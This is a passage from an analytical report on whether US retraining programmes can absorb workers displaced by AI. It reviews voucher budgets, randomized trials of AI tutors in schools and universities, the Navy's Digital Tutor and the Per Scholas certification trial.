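The working paper's figure of 6.1 million is probably the current one. It dates from January 2026 and covers more of the workforce than the chapter summary, which appears to come from an earlier draft. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) also used the 6.1 million figure when they presented the results at Brookings later that month, in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*.

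Counting more workers does not explain the whole difference. The working paper counts 2.4 million more highly exposed workers but 2.8 million more vulnerable ones, so at least 400,000 workers must have changed category. The middle group, whose capacity is neither above the median nor low, shrank from 7.5 million to 4.5 million. Manning and Aguirre may have changed how they score or divide occupations, or adding 56 occupations may have shifted the rankings.

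At 200,000 vouchers a year, training 6.1 million people would take about 30 years, and training the smaller count of 3.3 million would take more than 16. At 140,000 a year, which is closer to what the WIOA records show, the times are about 44 and 24 years. These calculations assume that every voucher goes to this group, leaving none for the low-income and displaced workers who use them today.

The comparison exaggerates the immediate need, because many of these workers will keep their jobs, and some who lose them will find others without a course. But the vouchers would cover only about 3 percent of the 6.1 million workers each year. If 10 percent lost their jobs in a year, that would be 610,000 people, three times the number of vouchers.

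The system is already small compared with ordinary job loss. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3.3 million long-tenured displaced workers over the three years to 2025, an average of 1.1 million a year. Even if all the vouchers went to these workers, more than four in five would not get one.

### New money and proposals

RAISE US added more than $500 million in June 2026, about as much as WIOA vouchers cost in a year. $500 million would pay for 200,000 vouchers at $2,500 each, or about 38,000 places at $13,000, the average cost of the programmes in the randomized trials. Those 38,000 places would cover 0.6 percent of the 6.1 million vulnerable workers. That is enough for a large experiment, which Roodman and Massenkoff recommend, but not for a national programme.

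Offering all 6.1 million a place at $13,000 would cost about $79 billion. The United States spends about $25 billion a year on Pell Grants, the main federal grants for low-income college students, which is 50 times what it spends on the vouchers. This suggests that retraining capacity is small partly because governments have chosen to spend little on it.

Some recent policy changes redirect existing money instead of adding to it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Labor Department encouraged states in August 2025 to use WIOA funds to teach AI skills, and published a framework for AI literacy in February 2026. Basic AI literacy is probably useful in most office jobs and doesn't take long to learn. But in Hyman and colleagues' August results, trainees who aimed for AI-intensive occupations gained less, which gives little reason to steer displaced clerks towards them.

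Jacobs and Canedy recommend more apprenticeships, partnerships with private employers and experiments to test which training raises pay. They also suggest that AI could help people find a suitable course. Someone with a voucher has to choose among more than 75,000 programmes without comparable figures on how graduates fare. An AI adviser would lack the same figures, so governments would have to collect and publish them first.

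AI tutors could increase the number of people the system trains if they made courses cheaper. If they halved the price of every course, the present budget of $500 million a year would pay for 400,000 vouchers a year, and training 6.1 million people would take 15 years instead of 30. Training them all in three years would require about two million places a year, which at $2,500 each would cost $5 billion a year, ten times the present budget. Even at half the price, it would cost five times the present budget. A capable tutor that people could use at home for almost nothing would ease the shortage of places much more, provided that they finished the lessons and employers trusted what they had learned.

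## Experiments on how much students learn from AI tutors

How much a cheap tutor at home could shorten retraining depends on how much people learn from it. Most experiments have tested school pupils and university students, not adults changing occupation. Their results range from a clear loss to a gain of almost one standard deviation, and much of the difference seems to depend on what learners get the AI to do for them.

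### From two standard deviations to smaller gains

In 1984, the American psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that pupils with a personal tutor scored two standard deviations (SD) above pupils in an ordinary class. If scores follow a bell curve, the average tutored pupil did better than about 98 percent of the class. Bloom found no cheaper method that matched a tutor. *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor in Schools Can Improve Learning Outcomes* (2024) lists his figures for the alternatives. Tests followed by feedback and corrective teaching added 1 SD, graded homework 0.8 SD, and homework without any follow-up 0.3 SD.

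Later research found smaller effects. In a 2011 review, VanLehn put the average effect of human tutoring at 0.79 SD. Software that responded to each step of a learner's work did almost as well, at 0.76 SD, while software that judged only the final answer had an effect of 0.31 SD. VanLehn pointed out that the tutored pupils in Bloom's evidence had to reach a higher standard before moving on than the other pupils did, which may explain part of Bloom's two standard deviations.

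*Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) reviewed 50 evaluations and found a median effect of 0.66 SD. The average was 0.73 SD on tests written locally by researchers or teachers, but only 0.13 SD on standardized tests. A tutor will look more effective on a test that covers exactly what it drills. The standardized-test figure may be the better guide for the customer service clerk, because an outside body sets her certification exam.

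*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a more recent pooled estimate of 0.29 SD for human tutoring programmes. That is still large for education, where the median effect across 747 randomized trials is 0.10 SD. A gain of 0.2 or 0.3 SD from a chatbot would therefore be a good result, though far below Bloom's.

### A chatbot that answers and one that gives hints

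*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two tutors based on OpenAI's GPT-4 with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. One worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The other had the correct solution to each problem, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

The earlier working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the four 90-minute sessions. In each one, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without any help. Each exam problem closely resembled one from the practice. Pupils in the comparison group practised with their notes and textbook. The average scores, out of 100, were these:

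| | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Unrestricted chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered exam scores by 17 percent. Pupils who used it did not think they had learned less. Pupils who received hints thought the hints had raised their exam scores, but they scored no higher than the comparison group.

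The chatbot's mistakes might explain part of the loss. When the researchers sent it the pupils' most common message, which asked for the answer, it was right only 51 percent of the time. Their estimates imply that nearly two-thirds of the loss would have remained if the chatbot had made no mistakes, although the margin of error is wide enough that none might have remained. Bastani and colleagues think pupils did worse mainly because they used the chatbot as a "crutch" and skipped the thinking. Today's models rarely get school mathematics wrong, which removes one source of harm but makes it more tempting to ask for the answer.

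Pupils whose chatbot gave hints avoided the loss, but they learned only as much as pupils with a textbook did in the same time. This tutor would therefore not have shortened a course.

### Tutors built around a lesson

Kestin and colleagues had a better result with 194 physics students at Harvard. In their crossover trial, every student learned some material from an AI tutor and some in class, so differences between students could not explain the outcome. The class used active learning, in which students work on problems instead of only listening, and the researchers built the tutor on the same principles. Students learned more from the tutor, and in less time, according to *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of what people retain after working with AI.

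This result is impressive because an active-learning class is a stronger comparison than a textbook. But some of the time saved may have come from letting students go through the tutor's lesson at their own speed, which a good workbook also allows.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) compared AI with human tutors in a trial of 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. The pupils answered mathematics questions on Eedi's learning platform. After a wrong answer, a pupil received a pre-written hint, an online chat with a human tutor, or an online chat with LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching.

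Chats with LearnLM and with human tutors each helped about 92 percent of pupils correct their mistake, compared with 65 percent for a hint. The first question on the next topic was a better test of learning, and 66.2 percent of pupils answered it correctly after help from LearnLM, 60.7 percent after a human tutor and 56.2 percent after a hint. LearnLM's lead over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of −1.4 to 12.4, so there may be no real difference between them. Its lead over hints is much more certain.

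However, a human tutor checked every message from LearnLM before the pupil saw it and changed about a quarter of them. Only five of the 3,617 drafts contained factual errors. More often, tutors stepped in because the model kept asking questions after a pupil had understood or run out of patience. An adult studying alone has no tutor to correct the model, and she may stop studying if its questions annoy her.

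The trial therefore provides evidence for AI working under a tutor, which lets one tutor help several pupils at once. This makes teaching cheaper without necessarily making learning faster. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) reports a similar result from 274 people. Hints written by ChatGPT improved their mathematics about as much as hints written by human tutors, and learners spent about as long on the problems. ChatGPT saved time in writing the hints, which matters for retraining mainly when a course has to change quickly.

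### What an ordinary chatbot added to 35 minutes of study

Contractor and Reyes tested a standard version of ChatGPT, without special instructions for teaching. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words. All the students could read an introductory text and search the web, and a random half could also use AI.

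Everyone then took a five-question test without help. About a week later, they returned for a ten-question test and a second essay, again without help. The researchers had not told them that more tests were coming, and no student reported studying for them.

| | No AI | AI allowed while studying | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the same day | 56.3% | 63.5% | 0.28 SD |
| Test a week later | 50.0% | 53.9% | 0.21 SD |
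| Essay on the same day, with AI available | 5.50 out of 10 | 5.96 | 0.34 SD |
| Essay a week later, without AI | 4.47 out of 10 | 4.79 | 0.24 SD |

These are the effects of being allowed to use AI, and only about 70 percent of the students allowed to use it did. For those who used it, the estimated effect on test scores was 0.41 SD on the same day and 0.30 SD a week later.

The same-day result is flawed because students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during the first test. Excluding the rule-breakers reduces the effect to between 0.15 and 0.27 SD, depending on how the researchers identify them. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, so that result is less distorted, but the effect is smaller and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

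It is also unclear how fast the gain faded. It fell by a quarter in standard deviations but by almost half in percentage points, from 7.2 to 3.9. The two measures differ because scores varied less on the longer test, so each percentage point was a larger fraction of a standard deviation.

Both groups studied for about 33 minutes. Students with access to AI spent about five percentage points less of that time on writing and correspondingly more on reading and searching. They also enjoyed the work more.

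A research assistant read the ChatGPT conversations and sorted the AI users by how they had used it. About 61 percent had used it only as a helper, mostly to explain concepts. Another 9 percent had it do the work for them, and 27 percent did both. On the same day, the students who had AI do the work submitted essays rated 1.50 SD above those of the group without AI. A week later, their unaided essays were 0.14 SD below that group's, and their test scores had fallen from 0.29 SD above that group's to 0.24 SD below. Students who had used AI only as a helper still scored 0.24 SD above the group without AI on the test.

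This fits the Turkish result, but only seven students were in the group that had AI do the work. They chose to use it that way, so they may have been less interested in the topic from the start. When the researchers had a language model sort the same conversations, it put 18 students in that group. The evidence that gains fade for such students needs support from other trials.

### Higher exercise scores without more learning

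The Technical University of Munich's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) reports no gain in learning from AI in a programming trial with 275 students. One group worked on an exercise with Iris, an AI tutor that gives hints but withholds full solutions. A second group used ChatGPT without restrictions, and a third used only ordinary web resources. Both AI groups did better on the exercise than the third group, but neither understood the concepts or the code better afterwards. Contractor and Reyes calculate that the effect on the unaided test was −0.07 SD for Iris and −0.01 SD for ChatGPT.

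The university's summary recommends carefully designed tutors like Iris, partly because only Iris raised students' motivation. Higher motivation could matter over a long course, but in this trial students who used Iris learned no more than those who used ChatGPT.

The Munich and Middlebury results conflict less than they seem to. The Munich study had about 92 students in each group, which gives a margin of error of roughly ±0.3 SD, so a true gain from ChatGPT as large as Middlebury's is barely possible. The Munich researchers also excluded 177 of the 452 students they had randomized from the analysis, which may have biased the comparison.

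*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, 2026) found a larger contrast in a smaller experiment with 55 programming students. Students who could use ChatGPT scored 89 percent on the coding tasks, compared with 53 percent for those who could only search the web, but they remembered less two days later. They credited themselves with only 45 percent of the code they had submitted.

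Contractor and Reyes compared their results with 14 other randomized trials, including those in Turkey and Munich, all of which tested students without AI at the end. The average effect was 0.19 SD, with a margin from 0.08 to 0.29. The trials varied widely:

| Learners and subject | AI help | Effect on unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| High school pupils in Turkey, mathematics | Unrestricted chatbot | −0.19 SD |
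| | Chatbot that gives hints | −0.01 SD |
| University students in Britain, Esperanto | ChatGPT | 0.04 SD |
| | ChatGPT with advice on using it to learn | −0.12 SD |
| High school pupils in China, physics homework over five weeks | Hints and feedback | 0.03 to 0.21 SD |
| Pupils in Sierra Leone, mathematics over eight weeks | Google's Gemini in half of the lessons | 0.26 SD |
| University students in Berlin, economics | Tutor available throughout | 0.34 SD |
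| | Tutor available after ten minutes of reading | 0.13 SD |
| Dental students in China, practical skills over one week | ChatGPT added to videos | 0.67 SD |
| Undergraduates, construction engineering | AI assistant | 0.09 SD |
| | AI assistant with a set sequence of prompts | 0.86 SD |

The six largest estimates in the collection come from trials with fewer than 200 people. Small trials produce more extreme results by chance, and researchers may be more likely to publish the striking ones, so the true average could be below 0.19 SD.

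An average may also combine effects that aren't comparable. Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues argue in *ChatGPT in Education* that some studies of ChatGPT change the teaching method along with the technology, which can make their effects impossible to interpret. In the construction engineering trial, for example, the assistant alone added almost nothing, while the assistant with a set sequence of prompts added 0.86 SD. Much of that gain may have come from the sequence, and a workbook with the same sequence might have produced some of it.

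### Why the same chatbot can help or harm

Contractor and Reyes explain these differences with a model of a student who has to learn a topic and hand in an essay. She learns by reading and by writing, and the essay gets better as she learns more. AI can explain the reading, so she learns more from each minute of it. But if AI writes the essay, her own effort no longer improves what she hands in, and she has less reason to read or write.

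A simplified version with invented numbers shows how large the second effect can be. Let r be her effort on reading and w her effort on writing, with

knowledge = a × r + 0.5 × w

essay quality = w + knowledge

The number a is how much she learns from each unit of reading. She chooses r and w to get the most from

v × knowledge + essay quality − (r² + w²)/2

where v is how much she values knowledge for its own sake and the last term is the cost of her effort.

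Suppose v and a are both 1. Without AI, the student puts 2 units of effort into reading and 2 into writing, and ends up with 3 units of knowledge. If AI explanations raise a to 1.25, she reads more because she learns more from it, and her knowledge rises to 4.1. If AI also writes the essay, she cuts reading to 1.25 and writing to 0.5, and her knowledge falls to 1.8, well below the 3 units she would have without AI.

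The student may accept a worse essay to save effort. With the explanations, her own essay would score 6.1, but she will hand in the AI's if it scores more than 4.2. If she values knowledge twice as much, her own essay would score 8.4, and she prefers the AI's only if it scores at least 6.5. This is encouraging for a displaced worker who needs the skill to keep her next job, but a worker who only needs a certificate and can get it by submitting coursework is more like the student who delegates.

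The model may also help explain the Munich result. ChatGPT can produce the work students hand in for a programming exercise, so any learning gained from its explanations could be cancelled out by students putting in less effort. The model explains the Iris group less well, because Iris withheld full solutions. Perhaps its hints made the exercise easier without making students think harder about the concepts.

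Trials that randomized how people use the same AI provide better evidence than the seven students at Middlebury. Contractor and Reyes found six such trials, which used methods such as withholding answers, giving written guidance and requiring students to take notes. In four of them, students steered towards using AI for learning scored 0.13 to 0.78 SD higher afterwards. The exceptions were the Munich trial and the Esperanto trial, where written advice led students to paste questions into ChatGPT less often but did not raise their exam scores. Advice alone may be too weak, since a tired student can ignore it.

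Withholding help does not always improve learning, though. In Berlin, students who had to read alone for ten minutes before they could use the tutor gained less than those who had it throughout. Struggling with a text is useful only if the student can make progress, and a timely explanation may keep her from wasting those ten minutes.

The loss can also appear quickly. Riva and colleagues describe experiments in which 1,222 people solved short arithmetic and reading tasks. After about ten minutes with an AI assistant, people who lost access to it solved fewer problems and gave up more often than those who had never had it. The drop was largest among people who had asked for answers instead of hints. Disappointment at losing the help may explain some of the drop, since ten minutes is a short time to lose a skill. The experiments didn't test whether employed workers lose skills over months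 of using AI.

### More learning per hour or fewer hours

AI tutoring would be useful to displaced workers if it helped them reach the same standard in fewer hours. But most of these trials gave every group about the same amount of time and measured which group learned more. Converting that difference into hours saved requires an assumption about how learning builds up over time.

At Middlebury, students without AI answered about 31 percent of questions correctly before studying and 56 percent afterwards, a gain of 25.7 percentage points. Access to AI increased the gain to 32.9 points. If students learn at a steady rate, those with AI would have needed 22 percent less time to gain 25.7 points (25.7/32.9 = 0.78). The same calculation using scores from a week later gives about 17 percent less time.

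But learning usually slows during a session. If it grows with the square root of study time, the last part of the session adds little, and students with AI could have stopped even earlier. They would then have saved 39 percent of their study time as measured by the same-day test, or about 31 percent by the later one. These figures are rough because the three tests used different questions and nobody at Middlebury stopped early.

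For the clerk, a saving of 22 percent would cut a six-month course by about six weeks. Her training time, including a four-month job search, would fall from ten months to 8.7, or by 13 percent. Under the keeping-pace condition, that would offset only a 13 percent fall in the useful life of her new skill.

Students who can choose how long to work may save time but learn less. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary school pupils who used AI for homework. The pupils who finished fastest accounted for most of the loss in exam scores, while those who spent as long as pupils without AI scored just as well. Finishing sooner is therefore evidence of faster learning only if the learners also pass the same test.

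The Harvard trial comes closest to measuring what retraining needs, because it found that students learned more in less time with the AI tutor. But its students did not keep studying until they reached a fixed standard. A direct test would count the hours each person had to study to reach a pass mark twice, a few weeks apart. It would have to include slow learners, since a tutor that helps quick learners finish early but leaves others stuck might still have a good average among those who pass. None of the chatbot trials described here ran such a test, although research on AI tutors in job training has compared courses of different lengths.

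### From one session to months of retraining

A gain of 0.28 SD from one session can't be multiplied by the number of sessions in a course. At Middlebury, AI increased what students learned in about half an hour by a little over a quarter. If it did the same in every session, and the clerk remembered as large a share of the material as she would without AI, she would finish her course having learned about a quarter more.

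Workers studying at home might learn less from AI than the students in the laboratory did. Those students had little else to do with their 35 minutes, so access to AI did not reduce their study time. At home, after a day at work, the clerk might ask the chatbot to finish an exercise so that she can go to bed. Even if she did this only once a week, the topics she skipped would slow her down, because later lessons build on earlier ones. But workers might also benefit more than the students did. An explanation that keeps a learner from getting stuck in the second week might keep her from giving up altogether, which a 35-minute trial can't detect.

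The longer trials are inconclusive. The Sierra Leone trial found a gain of 0.26 SD after eight weeks, but teachers ran the lessons and pupils had to attend. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of university studies, found no significant difference between short and long interventions. It also found that newer versions of ChatGPT did not teach significantly better than older ones, perhaps because the tasks rarely needed the newer models' abilities. The meta-analysis may have missed real differences, so it is a weak basis for predicting what happens over six months.

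Adults may also differ from the students in these trials. Middlebury is a selective college where students are about 20 and most already used AI. A 45-year-old who last took an exam at 18 may need more help with reading, mathematics or planning her study, which could make a good tutor more valuable to her. She may also find it harder to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) call the work of telling correct AI output from incorrect output the "judgement burden" and argue that it falls hardest on people who know the least. They studied a British economics course in which a tutor checked AI-made podcasts and study guides before students received them. Exam marks rose by 2.3 out of 50 compared with the trend in the other half of the course, and about three-quarters of the gain came from the weakest fifth of students. The study was not a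 randomized trial, and students may have moved revision time from one half of the course to the other. But for adults entering a new field, checking AI-made material may be worth the delay.

The tests also differ greatly from work. Five multiple-choice questions about gene editing measure whether a student has understood a text, but a support technician has to diagnose different faults that nobody has described correctly, while customers wait. Technicians will probably have AI at work, so an exam without it may be too strict in that respect. But they still have to notice when the AI is wrong, and none of these trials tested whether students could do that in a workplace a year later.

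A year-long trial would answer some of these questions, but developers would have replaced the tutor before the results came out. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes running many small randomized trials in schools and combining their results as the software changes. Its own trials, which the tutoring company Medly paid for, found that Medly's tutor improved 16-year-olds' written science answers in the short term, though some pupils dropped out before the final test. Such trials could track whether each new tutor still teaches well. For retraining, the most important test is a second one, given to the same learners months later, because without it the trials can't show how long the learning lasts.

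## Trials of AI tutors in job training

Most of the evidence on AI tutors in job training comes from two projects. In one, US Navy recruits spent 16 weeks with a tutor that taught them to run ships' computer networks, then outperformed sailors from a classroom course more than twice as long. In the other, some adults at Per Scholas had access to a tutor to prepare for the standard exam in computer support. They were more likely than those without access to earn the certificate soon after the course, although nearly half never opened the tutor.

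### How the Navy's Digital Tutor worked

The Navy trained about 2,000 recruits a year as information technology (IT) technicians, yet its ships' crews still referred about 5,000 problems a year to civilian experts on shore. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, set out to give beginners the skills of experienced technicians in 16 weeks, the time the Navy already allowed for their initial training. *Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) reports that 20 to 25 hours with Sherlock, the aircraft-electronics tutor, had already improved performance on rare, difficult faults about as much as four years on the job.

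The developers first interviewed technicians whose colleagues considered them the best, to find out which problems had taught them the most. They then auditioned civilian experts in half-hour sessions with a student and chose 24 who could both do the work and teach it. These experts taught 15 sailors, mostly one to one, for nearly all of a 16-week course, while the developers recorded the sessions. For each topic, an author (usually one of the tutors) worked with an engineer to turn the recordings into software. Finding the tutors and running this first course took about half the project's money.

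In the finished course, sailors worked with the same software used on ships. One part of the tutor tracked what they did and estimated what they understood, and another chose the next problem. A third conversed with them in writing and called a human instructor when it could not handle the exchange. The tutor rarely gave an answer or a direct hint. It asked sailors to explain both their right and wrong answers, and if they misapplied something they had already mastered, it let them continue until they noticed the mistake themselves.

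Sailors typically spent six hours a day with the tutor and two in a study hall, where a Navy instructor worked with about five of them. Anyone who finished a topic early got harder problems. The developers therefore fixed the length of the course and tried to raise the standard sailors reached, but a displaced worker might prefer to reach a fixed standard sooner.

### The test against classroom graduates and experienced sailors

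In March and April 2012, the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a federally funded research centre, compared three groups of 12 people. The first had just finished the tutor's course. The second had completed 35 weeks of classroom and laboratory training. Members of the third had an average of 9.6 years' experience, and their commanders had picked them as especially capable.

Teams of three spent two and a half days repairing faults taken from a database of 20,000 real requests for help, and half a day finding security weaknesses. Teams of six spent a day building a network. Each sailor also took a four-hour written test and appeared before a board of senior technicians for 20 to 30 minutes.

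| Measure | Tutor | Classroom | Experienced sailors | Tutor's lead over classroom | Tutor's lead over experienced sailors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault repair, points per team | 132 | 50 | 70 | 7.98 SD | 4.19 SD |
| Written test, out of about 350 | 272 | 164 | 132 | 3.54 SD | 3.11 SD |
| Interview, out of 5 | 2.65 | 2.11 | 1.93 | 0.89 SD | 1.07 SD |
| Network design, out of 5 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0.63 SD | 0.33 SD |
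| Security exercise | 44% | 45% | 69% | −0.03 SD | −0.97 SD |

The tutor's graduates solved 104 of the 140 faults they attempted. The experienced sailors solved 52 of 100, and the classroom graduates 33 of 87. The tutor's graduates also left less than a third as many harmful changes per fault as either other group.

The lead of 7.98 SD in fault repair is not comparable with effect sizes from ordinary education research. It comes from only four teams per group, and team scores usually vary less than individual ones, which makes the same difference look larger in standard deviations. IDA had tested an unfinished version of the tutor in 2010 with sailors working alone. Twenty sailors who had spent seven weeks with the tutor beat 20 graduates of a 19-week classroom course by 1.86 SD at repairing faults, which is still close to Bloom's two standard deviations.

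The network design result is weak, with only two teams per group. Fletcher and Morrison's summary gives the lead over the classroom group as a statistically significant 1.52 SD, but their detailed results give 0.63 SD, which is not significant.

### How far to trust the Navy result

Twelve people per group is too few to measure an effect precisely, but chance can't explain such a large gap on the written test. A standard approximation puts the true lead over the classroom group between 2.3 and 4.8 SD.

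The lack of random assignment is potentially more serious, because the groups might have differed from the start, but the selection probably favoured the classroom group. *A Digital Tutor for Accelerating Technical Expertise* (Fletcher and Casebeer, 2014) reports that the classroom group was made up of the first 12 students in a class of 30 to pass a certification exam, while the tutor's graduates were chosen at random from two classes of 20. The classroom group also had slightly higher aptitude scores.

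The tutor's graduates did no better than the classroom group on the security exercise. These graduates had learned much of the topic from lectures, because the expert who was due to teach it left shortly after the first course began and the developers never found a proper replacement. If the tutor's graduates had simply been more able or more motivated, they should have been ahead on this exercise too.

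The two courses also differed in content. Fletcher and Casebeer cite a Navy review which found that the tutor covered fewer of the Navy's learning objectives than the classroom course, but in more depth. The last 16 weeks of the classroom course prepared sailors for civilian certificates, partly with material from Microsoft and Cisco. A test made up largely of repairing faults favours the course with the most practice in repair, and the results might have been closer if the sailors had been compared on certificates. The result doesn't establish that 16 weeks with a tutor can replace everything taught in 35 weeks of classes.

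IDA and its partners also made this project's tests, and Kulik and Fletcher's review found that tutors appear much more effective on locally written tests than on standardized ones. The faults in the tests came from real ships, and a Navy command had checked that the written questions were relevant. But the developers had spent years refining the tutor to teach the same kind of work.

The interviews are less open to this objection because, after a common opening question, board members could ask whatever they liked, and they didn't know which of the young sailors had trained with the tutor and which in the classroom. The tutor's graduates led by 0.89 SD in the interviews, a quarter of their lead on the written test but larger than almost any result from the chatbot trials. This is probably the fairest single figure for the tutor's effect, and its graduates achieved it with less than half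 the training time.

### Veterans looking for civilian jobs

The Department of Veterans Affairs then paid for an 18-week civilian version of the course. Of the 100 veterans who started, 97 finished and 86 looked for work, according to *Digital Tutors Accelerate Acquisition of Technical Expertise* (Fletcher, 2017). Their average age was 30, and most were unemployed when they enrolled. Fletcher and Morrison report that all but one of those who wanted IT jobs had them six months after graduating.

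It is less clear how much the veterans earned. Fletcher gives an average starting salary of $73,000, while Fletcher and Casebeer give $65,000. *Digital Tutor Veterans Pilot Program* (Lepper and Newkirk, 2017) gives $54,500, rising to $73,400 by a later survey. Its figures exclude bonuses and cover 129 students, including some from later classes, which may explain part of the difference. Its starting figure is the lowest of the three, even though Newkirk worked for Acuitus, which developed the tutor and had an interest in good results.

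None of these sources compares the veterans with similar people who did not take the course, so the gain in pay is unknown. The veterans also scored unusually high on the military's aptitude test, averaging 87 on a percentile scale where 50 is the middle of the population, according to slides from the National Academies. Many of them might have found decent work without the course.

The trial cost $5 million, or about $50,000 per veteran, nearly four times the cost of an average American training programme. The course would still pay for itself in less than three years if it raised pay by $20,000 a year, but it would take 10 years if the raise were $5,000, even without discounting later gains.

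Employers doubted that anyone could be ready for a senior post after six months of study, so they often offered graduates beginners' jobs. Lepper and Newkirk believe pay rose quickly afterwards because managers saw what the graduates could do. This is plausible, but people who start on low pay in a growing industry often get large rises anyway. If they are right, some veterans spent part of their new skill's useful life in jobs that didn't fully use it.

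### Why the tutor did not spread further

The Navy adopted the tutor, and in January 2017 Lepper and Newkirk reported that a school in Pensacola, Florida, was using it to train hundreds of recruits a year. Later that year, participants in a workshop run by IDA and the National Academies agreed that such tutors were ready for wider use. But no comparable system has become common in civilian retraining.

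Cost is one likely reason. Fletcher and Morrison point out that whoever builds a tutor pays upfront, while the savings come gradually and often go to a different organisation. A Navy school that bought the tutor would pay from its own budget, but the benefit would appear years later on ships that needed less help from shore. A community college would be in a similar position, because most of the gain would go to its graduates and their employers.

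The tutor was also hard to reproduce. Expert programmers had to write it, and Fletcher and Morrison doubted that teachers could ever build something so complex with simple authoring tools. The material aged quickly too. The 2012 test used Windows XP, which Microsoft stopped supporting two years later. Language models could now do much of the programming, but a developer repeating DARPA's method would still need to find two dozen experts who teach well and pay them to teach.

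Some of the people who knew how to build the tutor have moved to other subjects. Matuschak reports in *DARPA Digital Tutor* that Eric Bailey, who describes himself as largely responsible for the tutor, joined former Acuitus colleagues to found a company that appears to focus on early mathematics.

### The Per Scholas trial

The American Institutes for Research (AIR), a nonprofit research organisation, worked with Per Scholas and the University of Memphis on a much smaller tutor. *Piloting Intelligent Tutoring Systems to Enhance Sectoral Training Programs* (Cade, Amin and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version. Learners on the 12-week IT support course were preparing for CompTIA A+, the usual entry-level certificate, which requires two exams. Each exam has five or six questions that describe a situation and draw on several lessons, and learners found these especially hard.

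The tutor gave learners similar practice questions. One on-screen character offered hints and explanations. A second played a fellow student who agreed with the learner's wrong answers, so that the first could correct the fellow student instead of the learner. After a set number of hints, the program showed the answer. The program cost about $0.90 per question for each learner, however often the learner came back, so 30 questions would cost about $27.

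The American Institutes for Research's *Intelligent Tutoring Increases Workforce Certification Rates by 25%* reports on a randomized trial of an AI tutor with 134 cohorts and 2,543 learners. In the trial, learners with access to the tutor were 25 percent more likely to earn their certificate within a month of the course ending. Access had no effect on whether they completed the course or earned additional certificates.

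The summary from the American Institutes for Research (AIR) doesn't give the certification rate in either group, so the 25 percent increase is hard to interpret. A rise from 40 to 50 percent and a rise from 60 to 75 percent would both count. AIR's *Boosting Readiness for Tech Careers with Intelligent Tutoring* puts Per Scholas's usual certification rate at 80 percent, but that cannot be the comparison group's rate within a month, because a 25 percent increase would bring it to 100 percent. If the 25 percent refers to odds, as results from some statistical models do, a rate of 80 percent would rise only to 83 percent.

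The summary also omits the margin of error. In 2023, the researchers planned to give the tutor to some classes and not others. If they did, the trial is less precise than if they had assigned 2,543 learners individually, because classmates share an instructor and tend to have similar results. The one-month limit also makes it unclear whether the tutor helped people pass who would otherwise have failed or led them to take the exam sooner. Passing sooner is still useful to someone without a wage, but it would matter less for pay in later years.

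AIR's summary still lists the employment and earnings results as expected in May 2026, and they do not appear to be public as of early December. The tutor may have only a small effect on employment even if it helps more graduates earn certificates. AIR reports that graduates with an exam-based certificate are about 72 percent more likely to find a job within four months than those with no certificate. For example, if 43 percent of graduates without a certificate and 74 percent of those with one find work in that time, raising the share with certificates from 40 to 50 percent would raise employment by about three percentage points.

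Even this estimate is probably too high, because people who pass exams may also be better at finding jobs. With 2,543 learners split evenly between two groups, the margin of error would be almost four percentage points, so the trial could easily miss an effect of this size.

### Why access is not enough

*What We Got Wrong and Right About Bringing AI Into Workforce Training*, a Work Shift article by AIR's Samia Amin and Per Scholas's Tamara Johnson, reports that nearly half of the learners never used the tutor. It attributes this to a preference for tools they already knew rather than any objection to the tutor. The article doesn't name those tools, but free chatbots were spreading during the trial, so some of the comparison group may have used one as a tutor.

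Learners who used the tutor opened it about six times, for an average of 22 minutes each time. This adds up to a little over two hours, which is surprisingly little practice for such a large effect. If non-users gained nothing, the effect on users must have been nearly twice the average. A large effect is possible because the tutor concentrated on the questions that learners found hardest, but it needs confirming in another trial.

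By comparison, the Navy's recruits spent about 480 hours with their tutor, assuming a five-day week. Their course consisted of working with the tutor while an instructor was in the room. The customer service clerk studying at home after work would have no set timetable or instructor.

School trials have found similar problems with use. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that gave elementary school pupils in two districts an AI reading tutor and time to use it. Some pupils, chosen at random, also worked with a person who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading. Among pupils without this help, 39 percent in one district and 47 percent in the other never used the tutor. Average use was about two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second, although the plan was for two 30-minute sessions.

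Human support increased use of the tutor by one minute a week in the first district, a gain that could be due to chance, and by more than four minutes in the second. Pupils with support also read 71 to 80 percent more stories. But use remained far below the 30 minutes a week that the tutor's supplier considers necessary, and reading scores did not improve. Stronger readers were more likely to use the tutor, so it mostly didn't reach the pupils who most needed practice.

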